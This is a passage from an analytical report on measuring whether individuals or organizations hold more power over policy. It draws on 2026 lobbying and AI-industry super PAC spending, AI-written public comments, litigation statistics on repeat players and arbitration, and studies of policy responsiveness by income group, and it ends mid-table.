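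Some donors do not appear in campaign finance records. Nonprofits and shell companies that do not disclose their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly twice the 2020 record (Petry, *Money in Politics Roundup*, 2026). Such groups also give to super PACs, which accurately list the group as the donor. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the two parties' four main congressional super PACs received $197.7 million from affiliated groups that do not disclose their donors (Issue One, *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether that money came from people or companies.

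Other donors stay hidden until after the vote. A super PAC formed shortly before a Kentucky primary spent $6.5 million to support a congressman and did not have to file its fundraising report until the primary was over. According to a CNBC analysis that Cameron cites, 22 super PACs formed in the last ten weeks of the 2026 midterm campaign and spent about $637 million. Petry adds that the public cannot see most payments to social media influencers because federal election rules do not cover them.

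### The AI industry's spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That is about 0.6 percent of all federal lobbying spending, if the total has stayed at its 2025 level. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI spent nearly $3 million in all of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

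Industry totals depend on which organizations are counted. Minkin (2025) counted $50 million from seven technology companies in the first nine months of 2025, or about $17 million a quarter. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. The second count covers 11 companies and their trade associations, so the difference is not evidence of growth.

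AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions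 more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections. Classified by named donor, Amodei's gift came from an individual and Anthropic's from an organization, although Amodei may have had a say in both.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
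| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

These results come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Totals differ between trackers. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million.

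Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Counting only wins and losses would therefore mean giving Leading the Future full credit for a result that may have done little for its policies. In Colorado and North Carolina, groups that favor stricter AI rules were on the winning side. On the day of the general election, individuals voted directly on AI data centers in 41 ballot measures and rejected them in 40.

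### Does spending measure influence?

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI networks, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, and only 10 of the 18 competitive races. This is Dahl's chameleon problem again, since a committee can win nearly every race by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

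Losses are hard to interpret too. Committees spend most where they fear defeat, so a candidate who loses after receiving $10 million might have lost by more without it. Calculating Dahl's *M* requires knowing the candidate's chances of winning with and without the money, and spending records don't include either figure.

Donors may also care more about how winners behave in office than about who wins. In April 2026, a subsidiary of the tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Within two weeks, Trump met the company's representatives, and the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that cleared the way for big tobacco companies to sell flavored e-cigarettes. The timing is consistent with influence, but it does not establish what the agency would have done without the gift.

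If money reliably bought policy, companies should spend much more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and it still holds. The $5.3 billion spent on lobbying in 2025 is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. The AI industry's $180 million in political gifts is about 0.01 percent of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth close to $1 trillion.

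In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as other people give to charity, and not as an investment. The three also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote, and found that roughly three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Their explanation of why people donate fits small donors better than it fits the backers of Fairshake or Leading the Future, who openly want particular laws.

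In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of whether greater resources help a side win in lobbying. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, and followed the 98 issues for four years. For each issue, they grouped the participants into sides and compared each side's money, staff and connections with the outcome. The richer side won only slightly more often than it would have by chance. On most issues policy did not change, which favored whoever was defending the existing rules.

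Other researchers have found large returns to lobbying. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied companies that lobbied for a temporary American tax break on foreign profits in 2004, and calculated that they saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. This calculation assumes that the entire saving resulted from lobbying, although Congress might have passed the tax break anyway. Karam Kang (2016) avoided that assumption by estimating how much lobbying changed the chance that Congress would enact particular energy policies. Kang found that lobbying changed this chance very little, but that the average return was still over 130 percent.

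Kang's result shows that lobbying can be profitable and still predict outcomes badly. Suppose a new law would save a company $1 billion, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 10 percent to 10.25 percent. The expected gain is

0.0025 × $1 billion = $2.5 million

which is a return of 150 percent. But the bill still fails about nine times out of ten, and a researcher with 98 issues could not detect a difference of a quarter of a percentage point. Baumgartner's finding is therefore good evidence that money seldom settles a contested issue, but weak evidence that lobbying has no effect.

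Defenders of the view that business dominates policy also reply that lobbyists often succeed by keeping an issue off the agenda. Baumgartner's sample includes only issues that some lobbyist was working on, so it misses proposals that supporters never brought forward because they expected to lose. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing laws reflect earlier contests, so the richer side may have won before the study began and now needs only to prevent change.

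Money can keep proposals off the agenda without being spent. White attributes much of the crypto committees' power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. When a lawmaker drops a bill because a super PAC holds $100 million in reserve, the amount held is a better indicator of the super PAC's power than the amount spent. MAGA Inc. had $342 million in the spring of 2026 and had spent less than $2 million on the midterms. To show that such reserves influenced lawmakers, a researcher would still need evidence of which bills they dropped and why.

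### Counting AI-run lobbying

AI could make spending a worse indicator by making lobbying cheaper. Suppose a trade association pays a firm $100,000 to write 500 different letters to officials, then switches to an AI system that writes 50,000 letters for $5,000. Its spending falls by 95 percent, even though it now produces 100 times as many letters.

Registration also depends on people, because the law defines a lobbyist as an individual who works for a client, which excludes software. An organization that let AI agents make most of its contacts with officials might employ nobody who meets the 20 percent threshold. An indicator of AI-run lobbying would therefore have to count contacts, including messages and draft amendments, and record whether AI wrote or sent them.

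Public comments on proposed rules are a good first source because US agencies must invite them before adopting most regulations and usually publish them. American law does not treat these comments as lobbying contacts, so they don't appear in lobbying reports. Automated comments were already a problem before modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million in the names of real people, mostly without their consent, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

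Many fake comments of that period repeated phrases, which made them easier to find. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people he asked to identify the fakes did no better than chance. Today's models write far better, so an indicator that relies on recognizing machine-written comments would miss most of them. It is more reliable to contact a random sample of the people named on the comments and ask whether they approved them.

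The share of comments written by AI does not show whether organizations are gaining power over individuals. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may use AI to explain how a housing rule would affect her, while a landlords' association may use the same model to write comments from a thousand invented tenants. Both count as machine-written. To distinguish them, the agency would also have to record who started each comment, who paid for it, and whether the person named on it had agreed to it. For example, an agency might receive 10,000 comments, 6,000 of them written by AI. If 1,000 of those came from people using AI to express their own views and 5,000 came from one company's campaign, the company produced half of all the comments.

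Agencies are supposed to respond to arguments rather than count comments as votes, so even a huge campaign may change nothing. A researcher could test a campaign's influence by comparing the proposed rule with the final one and looking for changes that only the campaign requested. Agencies increasingly have reason to use AI to sort and summarize comments, because people cannot read millions of them. An official may then see only the arguments that an AI system selected, and another AI system may have written the comments.

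## Court records: people and organizations as parties

Court records name the parties on both sides of a case, whereas lobbying reports leave out nearly everyone who lobbies on their own behalf. Many courts have kept these records for over a century, making them one of the few long series that include both people and organizations. Court decisions also matter because a ruling in one dispute can govern many later ones.

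### Who sues whom

According to the legal scholar Marc Galanter, about 40 percent of civil (non-criminal) cases in US federal courts in 1970 involved a person suing an organization, compared with 60 percent in 2005. He gave these numbers in a lecture that SUNY Buffalo Law School's *Planet of the APs* summarizes.

State courts, which hear the great majority of American civil cases, show a different pattern, with organizations appearing more often as plaintiffs than as defendants. In *The Public Ordering of Private Relations Part One* (1974), Craig Wanner found that local and national organizations made up 49 percent of plaintiffs in records from 1965 and 1970 in three large cities. Galanter's *Afterword Explaining Litigation* (1975) uses the same data but counts businesses and government bodies together, and finds that they made up 58 percent of plaintiffs but 33 percent of defendants. Debt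 collection has since strengthened the pattern. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2020 that debt suits grew from about one in nine state civil cases in 1993 to one in four in 2013. Nearly all the plaintiffs in these suits had lawyers, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the defendants.

The names on a case can give a wrong picture of who has a stake in it. Wanner notes in *The Public Ordering of Private Relations Part Two* that organizations listed as defendants often had nothing to lose. *Conclusion Disputes and Reported Cases* points out that insurers and trade associations may also take part in a case without being named in its title. When one driver sues another, for example, the record lists two people, although the defendant's insurer usually hires the lawyer and pays any damages.

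The results also depend on which types of cases are counted. *A State Court's Clientele*, a long-run study of 2,874 cases from one state court, leaves out family disputes, which came to dominate the court's work. These disputes are always between individuals, so including them would have made organizations seem to play a shrinking role as family cases multiplied.

A single dispute can also distort a count of lawsuits. Federal civil filings were 41 percent lower in May 2025 than in May 2020, according to *Civil Filings for May 2025* (2025) by TRAC, a research group that compiles US government records. Much of the difference probably comes from lawsuits over 3M's earplugs. More than 200,000 veterans and service members sued the company over hearing damage, many of them in 2020. TRAC sorts cases by subject and not by type of party, so its figures cannot be used to extend Galanter's series.

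### More suits, more power?

Galanter argued that people increasingly use the courts to control how organizations behave. On this reading, the rise from 40 to 60 percent shows individuals limiting the power of organizations. But he also observed that people deal with organizations more often than they used to, for example when a supermarket replaces a family grocery. More dealings lead to more disputes, even if customers are no better at winning them.

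Few grievances reach a court. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1996) cites studies showing that fewer than 10 percent of people harmed by medical malpractice or faulty products take legal action. The share of grievances that people pursue is a better sign of their power than the number of suits, and one can rise while the other falls.

Lawsuits against organizations can make up a growing share of the suits people file even as an organization that harms someone becomes less likely to be sued. For example, if people have 1,000 grievances a year against each other and 1,000 against organizations, and sue over 5 percent of each, half of the 100 suits are against organizations. If grievances against organizations then double but people sue over only 4 percent of them, suits against organizations rise from 50 to 80, and their share of all suits rises from 50 to 62 percent.

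### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter's *Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains how organizations gain an advantage in court even when judges are unbiased. It contrasts "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, who often litigate the same kinds of issue, with "one-shotters", such as an injured driver, who may go to court once in a lifetime. Repeat players know the procedure, keep specialist lawyers, spread their risk over many cases and can rewrite their contracts after a defeat.

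Repeat players can also influence the rules. Courts follow earlier rulings, and because they cannot hear every case in full, they encourage parties to settle. A repeat player can therefore settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favorable precedent.

An insurer might face 1,000 claims of $20,000 each that all depend on the same unclear clause. It pays the 20 strongest claimants in full, for $400,000, and lets a weak claim go to judgment. If the court accepts the insurer's reading of the clause, the insurer saves up to $19.6 million on the other 980 claims. The 20 claimants have good reason to accept, because people who will never sue again gain nothing from a precedent that helps strangers. The court record shows one win for the insurer but omits the 20 payments and the claims that people dropped after the ruling. This is a form of agenda control, because the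 insurer chose which claim a judge would use to interpret the clause.

Dan-Cohen emphasizes that repeat players need organization more than wealth. For example, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, spent about two decades choosing cases against school segregation before it won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. A researcher counting named parties would attribute that win to an individual, because the Brown in the title was a parent, Oliver Brown.

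### Who gets the lawyers

Lawyers' time is a direct measure of what each side can invest. *The Changing Character of Lawyers' Work* (Heinz, Laumann and colleagues, 1998) compared surveys from 1975 and 1995, each of about 700 randomly chosen practicing lawyers in Chicago. Interviewers asked the lawyers how they divided their time among fields of law, and the researchers classified the fields by their usual clients. The number of lawyers in the city roughly doubled between the surveys, so a group's share of legal effort could fall while the amount it received grew.

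| Usual clients | Share of effort, 1975 | Share of effort, 1995 | Change in total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations and other large organizations | 53% | 64% | about +140% |
| Individuals and small businesses | 40% | 29% | about +45% |

The organizational group includes unions and governments as well as companies. Business litigation grew fastest, from 4 to 14 percent of all effort. National figures for lawyers' income show a similar shift. The share from individuals fell from 52 percent in 1972 to 40 percent in 1992, while the share from businesses rose from 42 to 51 percent.

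Individuals in Chicago therefore received more legal work in total, and more per resident, because the area's population grew by only about 8 percent. Whether this made them more powerful depends on how much of the work went into keeping up with better-equipped opponents. In his lecture, Galanter argued that the growth of firms serving organizations had made law more technical and expensive. If so, a person in 1995 might have needed more hours of a lawyer's time to get the same result as in 1975.

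### Win rates and the selection of cases

If organizations have an advantage in court, they should win more often. Eisenberg and Farber examined 218,120 federal cases between parties from different states, filed between 1986 and 1994. They left out personal injury suits because companies almost never bring them. The table shows how often the plaintiff won.

| | Against an individual | Against a corporation |
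|---|---|---|
| Individual sues | about 75% | 50% |
| Corporation sues | over 90% | about 75% |

Corporations did better than individuals as both plaintiffs and defendants, but the two also tend to bring different kinds of claims. Plaintiffs won 99 percent of foreclosure cases and 28 percent of product liability cases. A bank that forecloses usually has a signed mortgage and a record of missed payments, while a customer who sues over a product has to prove it was defective.

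Eisenberg and Farber offer another explanation, based on who decides to sue. People differ greatly in how much they mind the expense, stress and conflict of a lawsuit. Those who mind least are the most likely to sue, and some of them bring weak cases. Companies are under more pressure than individuals to sue only when they expect to profit. Individual plaintiffs would then win less often than corporate ones, even before a perfectly fair judge. They would also take a larger share of their cases to trial, and they did, at 4.1 percent compared with 3.0 percent for corporations. Among cases that went to trial, the gap in win rates was small, with individual plaintiffs winning 59 percent and corporate plaintiffs 65 percent.

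The evidence for this selection theory is mixed. Defendants do not choose to be in court, so selection should make the plaintiff's identity matter more than the defendant's. Both mattered about equally in the raw win rates. Once the researchers controlled for the type of case, only the plaintiff's identity affected how often cases went to trial, as the theory predicts. The win rates are also incomplete, because the data listed no winner in 74 percent of the cases that ended without a trial. Selection and the mix of cases probably explain a good part of the corporate advantage, but not necessarily all. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead*, a study of state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970, attributes the stronger parties' advantage partly to their greater ability to litigate.

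Win rates can also stay level while the law changes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties settle the cases whose outcome they can predict, which leaves the courts with close cases that each side wins about half the time. If judges began to favor employers, workers would drop claims they used to win or settle them for less. The remaining cases would again be close, and the win rate would return to about 50 percent even though workers were worse off.

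### Businesses and free speech

In *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, Coates (2015) classified the parties in 423 Supreme Court decisions since 1946 on freedom of speech, press and assembly. The turning point was *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), in which the court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices.

| | Before *Virginia Pharmacy* | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases involving a business, per year | 1.5 | 2.2 |
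| Cases involving an individual, per year | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of cases involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Businesses' win rate | 20% | 55% |
| Individuals' win rate | 41% | 55% |

Coates concludes that corporations have begun to displace individuals as the direct beneficiaries of the First Amendment, though only partially, since individuals still appear in more of the cases. The kind of business that wins has changed more strikingly. Before 1976, every business that won sold expression, as newspapers and film companies do. Afterwards, ordinary companies began to win challenges to rules on matters such as advertising.

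The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, so they may not represent disputes in general. Coates therefore also examined the federal appeals courts, which have little choice over theirs. The number of their decisions citing *Central Hudson*, the 1980 case that set the test for restrictions on commercial speech, rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14.

It is harder to establish who benefits from a ruling than who won it. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) counts as a business case, but it also protects any citizen who criticizes an official. A consumer group brought *Virginia Pharmacy*, and the court relied on customers' interest in knowing drug prices. Both rulings benefited companies and individuals, which a count by type of party cannot show.

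### When organizations win

In a reply to Galanter's lecture, Dan-Cohen argues that victories by organizations may be less troubling than victories by rich people. He suggests that resenting a company's wealth is like resenting a car for its large engine. He adds that companies have a weaker moral claim to rights than people do, so legislatures can regulate them more strictly. Large organizations have also developed court-like procedures. For example, an insurance official who reviews a claim follows written rules and does not personally gain by refusing it. More people probably get this kind of hearing than ever went to court, although Dan-Cohen accepts that its quality is more doubtful.

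Dan-Cohen's argument is about fairness, and it is less reassuring about steering power. When a hospital and an insurer litigate over which treatments a policy covers, neither may be a sympathetic victim, but the ruling also affects patients who had no part in the case. In-house procedures give an organization more of this power, because it both writes and applies the rules. Dan-Cohen wants legislatures to control those rules, but worries that corporate political influence could prevent this.

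### Arbitration and AI-drafted filings

Many companies also keep disputes out of court by putting arbitration clauses in their contracts. These clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator, usually without a public record, and often bar people from combining their claims. Alexander Colvin estimated in 2018 that such clauses covered about 56 percent of nonunion private-sector employees in the United States, up from around 2 percent in 1992. A fall in employment suits could therefore mean that employers behave better or that workers have lost access to the courts.

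One-shotters sometimes use arbitration clauses against the company. More than 75,000 Amazon customers filed separate arbitration demands over its Echo devices. Each demand could cost Amazon thousands of dollars in fees, and the company dropped its arbitration clause in 2021. The customers succeeded because law firms organized them and so in effect made them a repeat player.

AI could also help individuals by lowering the cost of a lawsuit. People represent themselves mainly because they cannot afford a lawyer, according to research cited by Stanford's Rhode Center (2025). Someone with a 30 percent chance of winning $5,000 has a claim worth $1,500 on average. Paying a lawyer $3,000 to pursue it makes no sense, but spending $400 to file it with an AI system's help might.

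Eisenberg and Farber's reasoning implies that cheaper lawsuits bring weaker cases into court, so individuals' win rate could fall even as they become able to pursue more claims. Debt collectors can also use AI to sue over smaller debts. The share of debt cases that end because the defendant never responds is a more useful indicator than the win rate. That share should fall if AI mainly helps defendants. If AI mainly helps collectors, the number of suits should rise while most defendants still don't respond.

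Most evidence on AI-drafted filings concerns mistakes. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had invented, such as nonexistent precedents. Many of those parties had no lawyer. Competent AI-drafted filings are much harder to identify, so his database cannot show how common they are. According to a report on the legal industry from AI as Normal Technology, AI is likely to spread slowly through legal practice because lawyers have to adapt how they work. That argument applies less to people without lawyers, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice.

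Court records seldom show when an organization acted through AI. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers rejected his job applications, sued the software company Workday in 2023 over its screening tools. The employers are not defendants, so a count by named party would link their hiring decisions to Workday. Other applicants may never learn that software rejected them, which makes them unlikely to sue over it.

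## Statistical studies of whose preferences become policy

Government policy binds everyone, including people who never lobby, donate or go to court. To find out whose preferences policy follows, political scientists collect opinion polls on proposed policies, check which proposals later took effect, and estimate how much each group's support raised the chance of adoption. Policy responsiveness is how closely the policies adopted follow a given group's preferences. Some researchers also record what interest groups wanted, which lets them compare individuals with organizations directly.

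### Polls, proposals and interest groups

The political scientist Martin Gilens built the best-known dataset of this kind. It covers survey questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy, such as a cut in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Gilens and his assistants checked whether the government made each change within four years. The dataset has 1,779 proposals, not counting 84 that the government adopted only in part. About a third of the 1,779 (588) took effect.

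Polls sort people into broad income bands, so Gilens estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and the 90th to represent economic elites. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, according to *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026), by the political scientist Peter Enns.

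For organizations, Gilens and Page recorded the positions of 43 interest groups on every proposal. They took most of the groups from *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies and added industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They combined the positions into one score:

*S* = ln(1 + *F*) − ln(1 + *O*)

Here *F* is the number of groups in favor and *O* is the number opposed. A group with only a mild preference counts as half. Five groups in favor and none against give a score of 1.8, and ten give 2.4, so each additional group in favor adds less than the one before.

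### The 2014 result

Gilens and Page first estimated how well each group's preferences alone predicted whether a policy was adopted, then put all three groups' preferences into one model. A larger coefficient means that adoption follows the group's preferences more closely.

| | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

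Average citizens' preferences seem to matter when considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero once the model includes those of elites and interest groups. A proposal's predicted chance of adoption rises from about 18 to 45 percent as support among elites rises from one in five to four in five. The chance rises from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups go from strongly opposed to strongly in favor. These differences, 0.27 and 0.31, would be values of Dahl's *M* if the preferences caused the outcomes.

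Gilens and Page also analyzed business groups separately from mass-based groups such as unions and the National Rifle Association. The coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups. Their list included more business groups, and after adjusting for this, they found that a single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-based group.

News reports presented the study as evidence of oligarchy. In a comparison of individuals with organizations, however, affluent and average citizens both count as individuals. In the 2014 estimates, organizations and individuals therefore both have substantial influence, but people with middle incomes account for almost none of the individuals' share.

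### How reliable are the estimates?

The combined model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, which is a weak basis for saying that anyone dominates policy. Influence is still possible, since single yes-or-no decisions are hard to predict. The proposals also overlap. At least nine questions concern NAFTA, the free trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, so one government decision appears in the data as several wins for the affluent.

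A more basic problem is that middle-income and affluent Americans want very similar things. The correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always move together. When two predictors have a correlation of *r*, the margin of error for each grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *r*²)

which is about 2.9 at 0.94. Gilens and Page put the true correlation at 0.78, which gives a factor of only 1.6. They argued that the rest came from polling errors that affect all income groups alike, such as slanted wording, and corrected for it.

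One early critic created artificial data in which average citizens had a substantial coefficient of 0.41, and reported that the 2014 method still estimated it to be near zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens replied in 2016 that the critic had kept only about 5 percent of the artificial datasets, and that these were unrepresentative. When Gilens kept all of them and left the outcomes on a continuous scale, fewer than 1 percent of trials produced an estimate near zero.

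Gilens's reply largely answers that simulation. Correlated predictors widen the margin of error but do not push estimates toward zero, and the 2014 margins were small. However, those margins are right only if the correction for shared polling error is right. Enns found that the results change with the size of that correction, and he considers Gilens and Page's figure for it almost certainly too high. This is the more serious objection because nobody can observe the true figure.

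### When the middle and the affluent disagree

A simpler approach is to look only at proposals on which the majorities of the two groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this with the same 1,779 proposals in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017). The majorities agreed on 89.6 percent of them, which left 185 disagreements.

| | Took effect | Did not | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favor, affluent opposed | 20 | 58 | 26% |
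| Affluent in favor, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 37% |

The affluent got their way in 98 cases (53 percent) and the middle in 87 (47 percent), a gap that chance could easily produce. But most of the middle's wins were proposals that failed, and most proposals fail whoever supports them. Comparing adoption rates accounts for this, and those rates favor the affluent by 11 percentage points. Branham and colleagues call that difference statistically significant. In a standard two-sided test on their counts, however, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

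The affluent have a clearer advantage when the comparison includes the poor. Proposals that the middle and the poor favored but the affluent opposed took effect in 11 of 54 cases, or 20 percent. Proposals that only the affluent favored took effect in 35 of 91 cases, or 38 percent, almost as high as the 40 percent rate for proposals that all three groups favored.

The affluent did not always want conservative policies. For example, they supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, while the middle class opposed it. Of the proposals that took effect over the middle class's objections, Branham and colleagues classified 15 as conservative, 8 as liberal, and the rest as neutral.

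### Influence and agreement

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that middle-income people can be well represented even when their level of support for policies differs from that of the affluent. Suppose 72 percent of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, while the figures for the affluent are 60 and 40 percent. The groups differ by 12 points on both proposals, but school funding has more support than the minimum wage increase in each group. A government that listened only to the affluent would still give priority to the proposal that middle-income people favor most. Enns calls this coincidental representation.

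It appears to be common in Gilens's data. Middle-income and affluent people differed by more than 10 points on only 18 percent of proposals, and even on those the correlation between their preferences was 0.68. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by more than 10 points on 72 percent of proposals in polls from 1999 to 2002. It therefore mattered much more which party's supporters a government listened to than whether it listened to the middle or the affluent.

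Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* by distinguishing between getting a policy and causing it. He and Page had already written that ordinary citizens often win, but as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". He also maintained that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favored take effect. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison rested on 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different.

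Enns makes a good case that middle-income voters lost little in those years, but Gilens is right to distinguish between getting the policies one wants and having influence over them. A middle-income voter who gets whatever the affluent want has no more power than Dahl's bystander had over the traffic. This matters in practice because people without influence lose out when their interests diverge from those of the people who have it.

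### Why the data fit several explanations

To separate the influence of the rich (the 90th income percentile) from that of the poor (the 10th), Gilens had also run an analysis limited to the 723 proposals on which the two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. The coefficient was 0.46 for the rich and 0.02 for the poor. In 2026 Enns showed that this method can produce such a result even if both groups have equal influence. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

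Four invented proposals illustrate the problem.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the rich like more | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B, which the rich like more | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C, which the poor like more | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D, which the poor like more | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Between A and B, and between C and D, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points as support among the poor rises by 20 points. Combining all four makes that support seem irrelevant, because the average chance of adoption is 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favor.

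At least two explanations fit these numbers exactly. One is that the government listens only to the rich, and each extra point of their support adds half a point to the chance of adoption. Another is that both groups count equally, with each extra point of support from either group adding a quarter of a point, and something else, such as lobbying, adds 10 points to the chance of adoption for proposals that the rich like more.

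In his analysis of the real data, Enns allowed a higher starting chance of adoption for proposals that the rich liked more. The coefficients then became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich. He warns against concluding that the two groups had equal influence. In simulations where the government responded only to the rich, a comparable correction still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31. Gilens's data therefore cannot establish whether American policy responds to the poor.

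The higher starting chance could itself be a sign that the rich have more influence, but Enns doubts that it always helps them. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor favored a $700 million cut in Medicare. The affluent supported the cut more than the poor did, but most of them still opposed it, so a higher chance of adoption would hardly have helped them.

*Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), a published exchange with Enns, includes the objection that people always understood "rich people rule" as a relative claim, meaning that the rich have more influence than everyone else. Non-rich voters clearly have some influence, since Andrew Cuomo lost the New York mayoral election despite his wealthy backers. The relative claim is more plausible than the claim that non-rich voters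 have no influence, but the polling data cannot confirm it either, because rich and non-rich people's preferences are too similar.

### Evidence from Europe

Campaigns in northwestern Europe depend much less on private donors than American ones do. Ruben Mathisen and colleagues (2023) combined polls and policy records from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. They found that policy followed the preferences of affluent citizens more closely than those of poorer ones, although the gap was smaller under left-leaning governments. If the finding is right, campaign money cannot fully explain unequal responsiveness.

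Enns objects to the method, which uses the gap between two groups' support to predict adoption. In its simplest form the model is

adoption = *a* + *b* (*R* − *P*)

where *R* is support among the rich and *P* is support among the poor. The rich then have a coefficient of *b* and the poor one of −*b*, so the model cannot find that both groups have positive influence. Adding another term for support avoids this, but the result is then only a rearranged version of the ordinary model with both groups in it, and has the same difficulties.

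Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell studied about 3,000 proposals in thirty European countries and stated their result in the title of their paper, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*. Branham and colleagues found a similar result in the United States.

Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard systematically reviewed 25 studies and traced much of the disagreement in this literature to the choice of statistical model. Researchers who estimate responsiveness to each income group separately tend to find small differences, while those who put several groups into one model tend to find a large advantage for the rich. This is partly because the groups' preferences are correlated. If only the affluent had influence, and the correlation between their preferences and those of the middle-income group were 0.94, a separate estimate for the middle-income group would still be 94 percent as large as the one for the affluent,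 with support measured on the same scale. Separate estimates would therefore look almost equal whichever group had the influence. Combined models can in principle distinguish the groups' influence, but their results depend on a small number of disagreements between the groups and on assumptions about polling error.

Some researchers avoid opinion polls and study which classes gain from taxes and public spending. Their results suggest that the middle class has kept a stable hold over fiscal policy even as market incomes have become more unequal. This method measures what people receive, but researchers who use it have to assume that people want whatever benefits them financially.

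### The public compared with organizations

The preferences of rich and poor people overlap too much for researchers to separate their influence. Overlap is a much smaller problem when comparing the public with organizations, because interest groups and the public often want different things, so a model can estimate their influence separately. Enns reanalyzed all 1,779 proposals to make this comparison, treating the public as one group and rescaling each predictor to run from 0 at its lowest observed value to 1 at its highest.

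| | Coefficient | Standard error |
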